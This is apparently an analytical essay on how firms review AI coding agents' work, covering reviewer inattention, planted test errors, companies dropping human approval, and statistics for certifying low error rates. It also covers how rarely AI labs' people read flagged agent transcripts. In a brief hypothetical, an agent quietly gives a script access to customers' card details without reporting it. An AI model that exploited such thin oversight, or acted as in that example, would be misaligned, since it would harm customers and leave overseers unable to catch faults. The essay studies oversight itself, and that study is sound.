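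The effect may be smaller in a software firm than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, but reviewers of pull requests seldom get feedback that quickly. In two recent experiments, on spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, people became more reluctant to report targets when the targets were rare, but only if they got feedback. Small studies also tended to report the largest shifts, a possible sign of publication bias. Few studies tested targets rarer than 1%, as a reliable agent's errors would be. However, professionals fared no better than novices.

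Part of the effect may come from wandering attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to such lapses in attention. Money seems to help, as *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward reduces the low-prevalence effect.

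A pull request, like a medical scan, stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. Approving an agent's commands one at a time is more like monitoring an automated control system, which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). In a simple flight simulation, people handled tracking and fuel management while automation monitored the aircraft's systems and occasionally missed a fault. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability noticed its failures much less often than people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very well whether or not the reliability varied. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-Induced Complacency for Monitoring Highly Reliable Systems*, found that monitoring also got worse as the system became more reliable.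 An engineer who approves an agent's commands while writing other code is in much the same position as the people who had several tasks.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, tested the question more directly than the experiments on visual search and automation, because it involved people reviewing an AI's judgments. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, solely on the applicant's mathematical ability, which he could check against test scores. He randomly assigned recruiters to receive no AI advice, or advice that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. He told them how accurate their AI was and let them practice with feedback. He analyzed each recruiter's last 32 decisions, leaving out 19 recruiters who had failed an attention check.

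Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, opened fewer sections of it and followed the advice more often. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's regression results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the 75% AI and 74.4% with the 85% AI. The difference between the two AIs was not statistically significant, except on a ten-point score that also counted how confident the recruiters were. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, partly because the recruiters' instructions for the two AIs differed only in a few words and the stated percentage. He is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

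Collins also notes that the better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time. By his figures, the recruiters working with it must have overturned at least one in eight of its correct recommendations. They were less attentive than the other group, but they lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than through inattention. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a similar result from a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in which the AI did better alone than combined with people. If reviewers introduce errors as well as fixing them, review stops being worth its cost at a higher agent error rate than the break-even formula suggests, and more attention will not necessarily lower that rate.

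However, wrongly rejecting a pull request is easier to correct than a recruiter's rejection of good advice, which is final. It usually causes delay and rework, but the agent or another engineer can still show that the change was sound. Neither experiment gave people long coding tasks with tests to run, so both are better evidence about effort than about how many faulty changes a software reviewer would catch.

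### Fewer failures to learn from

Even a well-paid, attentive reviewer needs to know what a failure looks like. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, describes a "reliability paradox": as AI fails less often, people must do more of the work themselves to stay able to catch it. In his model, people learn only from failures and lose skill when they merely approve. The share of work they must engage with to keep their skill constant is

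h = γ / (φπ + γ),

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from failures and γ is how fast skill fades. One way to read the formula is as a balance. Skill gained on the share h of tasks, h × φ × π, has to equal skill lost on the rest, (1 − h) × γ.

Bauer calculates that a firm would have to give up 75% of the time agents save in software development, assuming a failure rate of 30%, and 92% in radiology, assuming a failure rate of 10%. If the software firm's learning and forgetting rates stayed the same, its share would rise to about 95% at a failure rate of 5% and 99% at 1%. These figures are calibrated illustrations in a single-author working paper, not measurements.

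The paradox disappears if reviewers learn as much from checking a correct output as from diagnosing a failure. The failure rate then drops out of the formula, and the required share for software is about 47% however reliable the agent is. If reviewers learn a tenth as much from a correct output, the share levels off at about 90% as the agent becomes more reliable, instead of approaching 100%. A reviewer who reads a correct change to the billing code surely learns something about billing, but probably learns less about how an agent can misread a refund rule and still pass every test.

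Bauer's main evidence that skill fades comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after they began using AI routinely. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the study was observational, so another change in the same period may have caused the decline. Other researchers have disputed that AI was the cause, and the paper carries a correction.

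A firm's incentives may discourage the practice its reviewers need. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that involves workers in tasks AI already does better, because it will need their skill when the AI fails. Greater reliability makes that need less likely, so the firm has less reason to pay for practice even as Bauer's required share rises. Workers can also take their skill to another employer, although good training may attract people to the firm.

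### How falling detection affects the decision to stop

Suppose the subscription firm's base error rate falls from 5% to 2.5% and its reviewers' detection rate falls from 60% to 30%. The agents now make 250 errors a day, and the reviewers catch 75 of them. This saves the firm $150,000, but the reviews still cost $200,000. If the reviewers still caught 60% of errors, they would catch 150 and save $300,000. The drop in detection doubles the break-even error rate to 3.33%, so review becomes uneconomic sooner as the agents improve.

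The firm's records would make the agents seem more reliable than they are. A manager who saw daily catches fall from 300 to 75 and still assumed a detection rate of 60% would conclude that the agents were making 125 errors a day. That is a base error rate of 1.25%, half the true rate and below the original break-even rate of 1.67%. The manager would end review, and escaped errors would rise from 175 a day to 250.

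Ending review is cheaper than continuing with inattentive reviewers, so the manager's decision makes sense if those are the only two options. But the firm could also spend more to restore detection to 60%, which at a 2.5% error rate would be worth up to $10 per task on top of the $20 it already pays.

### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to add sentinel tasks, where the firm already knows the AI's output is wrong. The firm mixes these in at random and pays a bonus for each planted error that the reviewer corrects. The reviewer then chooses effort so that

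ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e),

where ρ is the share of sentinel tasks and b is the bonus, again for a reviewer who cares only about average pay. The agent's own error rate no longer appears. If one task in 20 at the subscription firm contains a planted error, a bonus of $1,333 sustains a 60% detection rate. The expected cost is $40 per reviewed task whether the agent's error rate is 5% or 0.1%, before the cost of preparing the planted errors.

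This solves the incentive problem, but it doesn't make every review worthwhile. At $40 per review and 60% detection, the break-even error rate is also 3.33%. At a 5% error rate, planting errors would double the net gain from review, from $10 per task with inattentive reviewers to $20. At 2.5%, where attention is worth only $10 more per task, the scheme costs too much. At 0.1%, the firm would be paying $40 to prevent $1.20 of loss.

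The scheme also depends on reviewers not recognizing the planted errors. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output or reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected, which are harder to tell from new ones. Reviewers who suspect that a task contains a planted error still have a reason to check other tasks, as long as they can't be certain which ones do. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data, but assumed that reviewers would respond to pay as the model predicts. The savings they report, roughly 70% to 80% of the labeling budget, therefore aren't evidence of how real reviewers would behave.

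Experiments with people have had mixed results. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help searchers find rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long stretches of rare targets without feedback. It also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials, cases with a known answer, improved sensitivity no more than having two people screen each case. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from 2026, still describes the low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare, as particularly stubborn. For the subscription firm, planted errors might therefore help reviewers catch more mistakes but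 also lead to more needless returns.

Planted errors would at least give reviewers failures to learn from. With one planted error in every 20 tasks and an agent that fails 1% of the time, reviewers see a failure in about 6% of tasks. In Bauer's model, this lowers the share of work reviewers must engage with from 99% to 94%, if they learn as much from a planted failure as from a real one.

A firm can only plant errors it has seen or can imagine. If it keeps planting errors that treat every month as thirty days long, its reviewers will get better at checking dates, and their score will measure how well they find that kind of mistake. The score is weak evidence of whether they would notice that an agent had given a refund script access to every customer's card details without reporting it. Paying reviewers a bonus for finding planted errors may even make them less likely to notice such a fault,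 because once they learn what the firm plants, they earn nothing extra by looking for anything else.

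## Are firms dropping human review, and is reliability the reason?

When reviewers stop reading closely, a firm can pay to restore their attention or stop requiring their approval. Several software companies no longer require human approval for part of their code. Most of the figures on this practice come from the companies themselves, and one of them, Anthropic, sells the software that replaces the reviewers.

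### One company over 28 months

The longest record comes from He and colleagues, who followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. By April 2026 the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

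The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which human reviewers left written comments also fell, from about 39% to 21%, and they approved about half without comment throughout.

The company also had more to review, because its engineers opened 3.1 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025. The table sets early 2025 at 100 pull requests and applies the shares to that growth, so its figures are approximate.

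| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by software | 19 | 260 |

People therefore reviewed more than twice as many pull requests, but the number that went through without human review rose ninefold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

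The revert rate stayed flat or fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been generally busier. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They don't claim that quality held, because these measures miss some defects and incidents, as well as code that has become harder to maintain.

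He and colleagues do not name the company. It may be one of the firms whose posts appear below, so the paper's figures and those in the posts may not be independent evidence.

### Vercel's trial with low-risk changes

A firm can also sort changes by risk and keep human review only for the dangerous ones. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a trial of this approach at the web-hosting company, in one large repository with more than 400 pull requests a week. Before the trial, every pull request there had needed a person's approval.

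Google's Gemini, an AI model, now labels each code change high or low risk. Changes to login, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure count as high risk and still need human review. Changes to styling, documentation, tests or features that are switched off count as low risk, and software approves them. The model must quote lines from a change before labeling it, so that the label is based on the code and not the title. Each assessment costs about five cents.

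Vercel first hid the labels from engineers, then showed them and let engineers dispute them, and only then allowed automatic approval. It decided in advance to end the trial if the revert rate rose above 5.1%, three times its usual 1.7%.

The model mislabeled 8% of security changes and 7% of data-integrity changes as low risk. Two fixed rules catch some of these. Any change to 100 or more files counts as high risk, and changes to certain protected parts of the code always need a person's approval.

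During the trial, 671 low-risk changes skipped human review, and engineers reverted none of them. They reverted two (0.39%) of the 513 low-risk changes that a person reviewed.

The trial recorded no reverts among the 671 unreviewed changes, but their true revert rate could still be above zero. Vercel gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.6%. At that rate, one would expect about four reverts in 671 changes, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. The trial also doesn't show that skipping review was safer. Both reverts were in the reviewed group, but that would happen about 19% of the time even if review made no difference.

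Vercel also did not assign changes to the two groups at random. Review of low-risk changes had become optional, and the reviewed group consists of the 43% that someone reviewed anyway. If engineers asked for review when they were unsure of a change, the reviewed changes were riskier from the start, and review could have prevented several reverts without the comparison showing it. In addition, 70% of these voluntary reviews contained no comments, so the trial mostly compared no review with approval without comment and does not show what careful review would have caught.

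During the trial, Vercel had to roll back one change to how the site redirects visitors because it caused an incident. The model had labeled the change high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it. Human approval therefore doesn't guarantee that a change is safe, but one case isn't enough to tell how often reviewers miss such faults.

Vercel reports that human review improved where it remained. Reviewers' workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. Large, high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. The extra time may have helped, but so may the warning the software now posts on every high-risk change. Reviewers still rubber-stamped about 12% of high-risk changes, much as before.

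### Intercom's automatic approvals

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that software approves over 19% of pull requests in the company's two main codebases with no human reviewer. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, divides the review among several agents, including one that checks whether the change does what its description claims and another that looks for errors in its logic. The system won't approve large changes, so engineers have to break them up, and any engineer can still ask for a human review.

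In Intercom's pilot of more than 100 pull requests, engineers reverted none of the changes that the software approved. If the pilot had close to 100 pull requests, the method behind Vercel's bound gives an upper limit of about 3.7% on the revert rate, more than twice Vercel's usual rate. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, AI wrote, reviewed and approved 497 changes, for which Intercom gives no separate revert count.

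It reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to the backend, the part of the software that runs on the company's servers, and 5.39% of human-written ones. For the frontend, which users see, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%.

People and agents may have been doing different work, which would make the tenfold difference weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. Agents drive over 93% of Intercom's pull requests. The few that people still write may include ones that agents failed at, or that were too urgent or too vague to hand over.

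The comparison also doesn't show what happens without human review. If agents drive 93% of changes and software alone approves 19%, a person still approved about four in five of the agents' changes, so most of the AI-written code with the low revert rate had passed human review.

### Anthropic's coding agent

Users of coding agents have also cut back on approving each action individually. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions. These users had fewer than 50 sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

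Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when needed. But users who approve each step can refuse one instead of interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions may just replace refusals.

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace user approval of each action by default on most plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic says that in its own testing, the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. Since the change, users who don't approve each action may simply have kept the default setting.

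Claude Ship, which Anthropic launched on November 23, 2026, applies the same idea to finished changes. One agent reviews a pull request, another fixes the problems, and a third approves the change if the team's written policy allows it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) explains that, with the right settings, a pull request can be merged without a person touching it. When Anthropic first released the reviewing agent, it had told Reddit users through its account, u/ClaudeOfficial, that approval was "still a human call."

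Anthropic's advice to customers remains cautious. It recommends that most begin in an observe-only mode before they rely on the software's approvals, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). In its customer course, *AI in the PR review loop*, Anthropic still tells firms to require a person's approval if they want to keep the author and the approver of a change separate. Spargo (2026) reports in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* that Anthropic's own practice also varies with risk. Changes to written instructions may need no human approval, ordinary product changes may need one reviewer, and the riskiest may need two.

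According to company figures quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, the team that builds Claude Code more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged between June and September, and the share it reverted fell by over 40%. Nobody has checked these figures independently. The total number of faulty changes may also have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the team reverted 20% more changes than before. Automated review was only one layer of the team's process, so the figures can't show what it contributed.

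### Records that almost nobody reads

AI companies also check their internal agents for misbehavior, such as attempts to get around restrictions. They examine transcripts, which record what an agent did during a task. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organization that studies the risks of advanced AI, use what the companies have published to estimate how many of these transcripts a person sees (*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

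One estimate, inferred from OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it monitors its coding agents, is that the monitoring system escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding transcripts for review.

The estimate for Anthropic combines its August 2026 risk report with a post on the pace of AI development. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, so the agents must produce 50 to 100 million a week. People review about 50 a week, at most one in a million of the total. The estimate covers only the company's most-used internal platform.

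The estimates cover only dedicated safety review, not engineers reading pull requests, so they don't show that 99.99% of the agents' code goes unread. They show how little dedicated safety review takes place, but without an earlier figure for comparison, they don't show whether the companies have cut it.

The volume of transcripts could explain such low shares even if reliability had not improved. Reviewing 50 million transcripts a week at one minute each would take about 21,000 full-time reviewers.

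### What explains the decline

If agents become more reliable, the break-even calculation gives firms a reason to review less. But firms would also review less if their reviewers couldn't keep up with the volume, if waiting for approval cost too much, or if they found that reviewers were approving most changes without reading them. These companies faced several of these pressures at once, so the decline in human review alone doesn't show which one caused it.

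The companies mostly cite speed and volume as their reasons. Intercom writes that people lack the time and mental capacity to review so much AI-generated code properly. Anthropic says that people can easily keep up with approving every change when people write every line, but that Claude now writes most of the Claude Code team's code. Vercel complains of delay. These public posts are meant to make the companies' decisions look good, so they are weak evidence on their own. However, a company that wanted to reassure customers would have good reason to cite its agents' reliability instead.

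The growth of automated review is also evidence against reliability as the main cause. The company that He and colleagues studied extended automated review to most of its pull requests, whereas firms should have cut back on all costly checks if errors had become too rare to be worth looking for.

Automated review, if it is cheap enough, might still be worth buying at error rates too low to justify human review. But Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives an average cost of $15 to $25 per review, about as much as the invented subscription firm pays a person. A firm that buys reviews at that price evidently still expects to find errors worth catching. It saves its engineers' time and the wait for a reviewer. This argument is weaker for the company in the study by He and colleagues, because they don't report what it paid.

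#### Too many changes for the reviewers

The timing at He and colleagues' company also points to volume, because the review queue grew before the company shortened it by sending work around the reviewers. Through 2025, as changes arrived faster than people could review them, the 90th percentile of the time from first edit to merge rose, peaking near 66 hours. It fell in early 2026, when more changes bypassed careful review. For merged pull requests where a reviewer still left comments, it remained around 73 hours, compared with about 63 before the surge.

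Reviewers also did not treat AI-written changes as safer. He and colleagues compared AI-written changes with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After June 2025, the AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. If trust in AI had driven the decline, people would probably have reviewed these changes less. The comparison shows only a correlation, since the company decided which changes to label as AI-written.

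Better models may still have contributed. Anthropic released three during the study, while the company's use of AI was climbing steeply. He and colleagues looked for a jump in output after each release. They found an equally large jump in August 2025, when no new model came out, so they could not separate the effect of better models from that of heavier use. They didn't run this test on review.

Reliability could also reduce review indirectly. Agents that succeed more often produce more changes worth submitting, and reviewers can't keep up. Better agents would then be the underlying cause, even though no manager had decided that their errors were too rare to justify review.

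#### The cost of waiting

At Vercel, delay seems to have been a bigger problem than the volume of reviews. Before the trial, its reviewers handled only 13 pull requests a week, yet the average change waited 29 hours to be merged. Engineers had been waiting for colleagues to be available. Once low-risk changes no longer needed human review, the busiest time for merging moved from mid-afternoon to between 6 and 10 p.m., and more merges took place on weekends.

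The faster agents work, the more output a firm loses while they wait for a human. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude sessions are idle about 80% of the time, waiting for human input. Removing that wait would make such a session five times as fast, while an agent that did its own part instantly would shorten it by only a fifth. A firm therefore has a strong reason to remove human approval even if its agents' error rate stays the same.

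The break-even formula can include this cost. Suppose that each review at the subscription firm delays a change by a day, and that the delay costs $30 on top of the $20 for the reviewer. The break-even error rate then rises from 1.67% to 4.17%. A manager who counted the delay might end review at an error rate of 3%, and would be right that review now cost more than it saved, but the reason would be the delay rather than a lower error rate.

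#### Reviews that were already perfunctory

Before its trial, Vercel found that reviewers had approved over half of pull requests without comment, and 18% in under five minutes. It concluded that mandatory review "was already theater." Before Anthropic introduced its reviewing agent, only 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments, according to the company's Reddit account.

By then, agents were already writing code at both companies, so reviewers might have relaxed because the agents were good. The longer record of He and colleagues makes that less likely as a general explanation. Silent approvals made up about half of pull requests throughout their study, including early 2024, when AI wrote almost none of them, so reliable agents can't have caused the early ones.

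Approving a change without comment isn't necessarily careless, since a sound change may need none. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approved 93% of agents' permission requests, but that figure doesn't show whether users were careless either.

Even where review had become a formality, a firm did not have to end it. Vercel's results on high-risk changes suggest that reviewers may pay more attention when they have fewer, better-chosen changes to review. Finding that reviewers catch little explains why a company expects to lose little by dropping review, but not why it doesn't try to improve review instead.

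#### Where reliability does matter

Anthropic's study of Claude Code offers some support for reliability as a cause, but its evidence concerns what users believe about the agent. Users may approve more actions automatically because they have learned that the agent seldom does harm. They may also be tired of the prompts, or have only just discovered the automatic approval setting, since manual approval was the default at the time. People who use the agent for hundreds of sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

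Another result from the study suggests that better models were not the only cause. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted runs grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that users were gradually giving the agent freedom that existing models could already handle.

At Vercel and Intercom, reliability was a condition for dropping review. Vercel would have ended its trial if the revert rate had risen too far, and Intercom ran a pilot before it expanded. Both kept human review for some of the changes most likely to cause trouble. An agent that broke the site every day would have failed these tests, even if the review queue had been very long.

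However, some of the reviews they dropped may never have been worth doing. Suppose a wrong button color costs the subscription firm $100 to fix. A $20 review that catches 60% of such errors breaks even only if at least a third of the changes are wrong. Few engineers make mistakes that often, so the review would have lost money even when people wrote all the code. A firm can find such reviews by sorting changes by risk, even if its agents haven't improved.

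A clearer test would be to give a firm's engineers a better model while holding the number of changes and reviewers steady, and see whether human review still fell. None of these companies reports such a test. The answer matters because if volume and delay are driving the decline, human review will keep shrinking even if agents stop improving, or start to fail more often as firms give them harder work.

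## How can a firm know that the error rate is low enough to stop checking?

A firm can tell whether dropping review saves money only if it knows its agents' base error rate. Published benchmarks don't measure that rate. The firm can measure it directly with an audit, in which a person checks a random sample of outputs and counts the errors.

### What a run of clean audits shows

If the base error rate is p, the chance that n audited outputs are all correct is

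(1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent's error rate is 3/n, the chance that n audits find no errors is about 5%. After n clean audits, a firm can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% means that an agent with an error rate of 3/n or more would pass this test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular agent's error rate is below 3/n.

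If an auditor notices only a share d of errors, the firm needs about 3/(d × p) audits that find no errors to rule out an error rate of p. The table applies this formula to the subscription firm, whose figures are invented and whose break-even error rate is 1.67%.

| Error rate to rule out | Audits needed if they catch every error | Audits needed if they catch 60% | Cost at $20 each, catching 60% |
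|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67% | 180 | 300 | $6,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 | $10 million |

The $6,000 in the first row is three times the firm's loss from one escaped error. That ratio holds for any firm whose audits cost as much and catch as many errors as its ordinary reviews, because the break-even rate is the cost of a review divided by d × L. A firm that still reviews everything is already paying for these audits. At 10,000 tasks a day, the subscription firm could collect 300 audits in under an hour.

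However, a good agent can easily fail the test. An agent with a true error rate of 0.6% would get through 300 audits without an error only about 16% of the time. The firm can allow for a few errors by auditing more outputs, about 470 to allow one error and 630 to allow two. It should choose the number of audits and allowed errors in advance. An agent at the break-even rate has a 5% chance of passing any one set of 300, but if the firm kept starting again, the agent would have a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 tries.

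The firm also has to know what share of errors its auditors miss. If they catch 30% of errors instead of 60%, then 300 clean audits rule out only error rates above 3.3%, twice the break-even rate. The firm can measure its auditors' detection rate by planting errors, but only for the kinds of error it thinks to plant.

Lijo applies the rule of three to the decision to stop checking. In the worked example, a firm with a threshold of 0.85% would need 352 clean audits. In the experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 briefs without an error, which puts its error rate below 2.1%. A full check broke even at 4.5%, so Lijo concludes that the review could have been skipped, "but only because someone counted." The calculation treats the 140 briefs as independent, which Lijo concedes is generous because they came from only 20 sets of company filings. If briefs from the same set were always right or wrong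 together, they would count as only 20 audits, and the upper limit on the error rate would be about 14%.

### Very rare failures

It is fairly cheap to check the average error rate but expensive to check the rate of a rare, costly error. Suppose again that a few of the subscription firm's errors cost $2 million each. Reviewing every task for such errors costs more than it saves when they occur less than once in 60,000 tasks. To show that they are that rare, the firm would need to audit 300,000 tasks without finding one. This would cost $6 million and mean reviewing every task for 30 days.

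Engineers faced this problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. On average, it would take over a million years of testing a single copy to see one failure, or 114 years of testing 10,000 copies at once.

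Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the software, a failure-free period gives even odds that the next failure will come within another period of the same length. Counted in tasks instead of hours, the subscription firm should expect an even chance of an error in the next 300,000 tasks after 300,000 without one. An observer can be confident of a much longer run without failures only if they already had other grounds, before the test, for believing the software was that reliable.

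Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't remove the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini give test data for a command and control system whose engineers tried to do this. The estimated time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold, but this took almost 12 times as much total testing. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less.

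Butler and Finelli do accept that testing can establish very high reliability for a system that receives inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in a test. If the system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. An AI agent suits this approach better than a flight computer in some ways, since a firm could run many copies on past tasks at once. But as Butler and Finelli point out, someone must still decide whether each answer is right.

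In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment and the judge of the answers are reliable. If the subscription firm's automated judge shared the refund code's mistaken assumption that every month has thirty days, the code could pass 300,000 tests despite the error. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence a firm can afford to collect.

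Another reply is that most systems don't need such extreme reliability. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop asks whether even safety-critical software needs it. For errors that cost $2,000, the subscription firm needs to show an error rate of 1.67%, which it can readily do. The classic results apply to the firm only where one failure could cost millions or harm people irreparably.

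Some doubt remains even when the target is easy. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that engineers can rarely be certain of a reliability claim and should treat their confidence in it formally. Suppose that after a clean set of audits, the subscription firm's manager is 95% sure that the error rate is 1%, but sees a 5% chance that the sample missed the harder tasks and the rate is really 20%. The average, weighted by these probabilities, is 1.95%. That is high enough to make review worth paying for, even though the manager is almost sure that the true rate is low enough to stop.

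### Estimating rare failures from fewer runs

Unlike a flight computer, an AI model assigns a probability to each word or piece of code it might write next, so a researcher can sometimes estimate how likely a failure is without waiting for one to happen.

Testing a model once per request can miss failures that appear over many runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it generated 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

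To avoid so many runs, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model so that it fails often, sample from it, and correct for the alteration. If the altered model writes a certain bad answer one time in ten and the original writes it one time in 10,000, each appearance of that answer in the sample counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000. Direct counting would need 10 to 20 times as many.

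Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a failure closer to a coding agent's work. They trained a model to compare two secret codes so that the comparison always takes the same time, because a plain comparison can leak information through its running time. In 2,000 runs, neither the original nor the retrained model would typically make the mistake of using a plain comparison, so the test couldn't show whether the training had helped. Measuring the failure rates directly took a few hundred thousand runs.

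One method for estimating rare failure rates reverses the change that training made to the model's probabilities and pushes further in that direction until the failure becomes common. It measures the failure rate at that point and uses it to extrapolate the rate in the real model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With about 1,000 labeled runs, the method could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000.

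Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by adjusting the model's weights. They used two small models, one of them GPT-2, and events they could verify independently. For GPT-2 and events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, left the model unchanged and concentrated their sampling on partial outputs that looked likely to end in the failure.

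In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues instead forecast a model's behavior over many more requests than they tested. They estimate how likely each test request is to produce the bad behavior, then extrapolate the trend among the riskiest requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. For the subscription firm, 90,000 tasks is nine days of work. The forecast assumes that later requests resemble the ones tested.

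These methods could make a developer's safety tests far more informative, but they don't yet give a firm its base error rate. The researcher has to specify the failure in advance and have an automatic way to recognize it. Most of the methods need a model's internal states or probabilities, which a firm that rents a commercial agent usually can't see. They also mostly estimate the risk for a given prompt, but an agent gets a new task each time and takes many steps to finish it. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change the failure rate by orders of magnitude.

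Underestimates do more harm than overestimates here too, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score these methods that can penalize underestimates more heavily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy."

### What the firm stops seeing

While people review the work, the firm learns about errors that nobody would otherwise have noticed. Once review stops, the firm learns only about errors that cause visible trouble, mostly through reverts and complaints.

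Reverts undercount errors, because a revert happens only if an error produces a symptom, someone notices it, someone traces it to the right change, and an engineer undoes that change instead of patching it. Even if each of these four steps happened 70% of the time, reverts would record only 24% of errors. At a base error rate of 1%, the subscription firm would see a revert rate of 0.24%. If the error rate then tripled to 3%, it would be above the break-even rate of 1.67%, but the revert rate would be only 0.72% and would still look safe. Vercel's record of no reverts in 671 unreviewed changes likewise puts an upper limit on its revert rate, not on its error rate.

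Customers also leave many errors unreported. On a $30 monthly fee, the thirty-day mistake changes a refund by at most $2. Customers who receive too much have no reason to complain, and few of those who receive too little will count the days. Across thousands of cancellations, the total loss could still be large.

The share of errors that surface can also change. When engineers no longer read the agents' code, they know it less well and are slower to trace a fault to its source. If the error rate doubled while the share of errors leading to a revert halved, the revert rate would stay the same.

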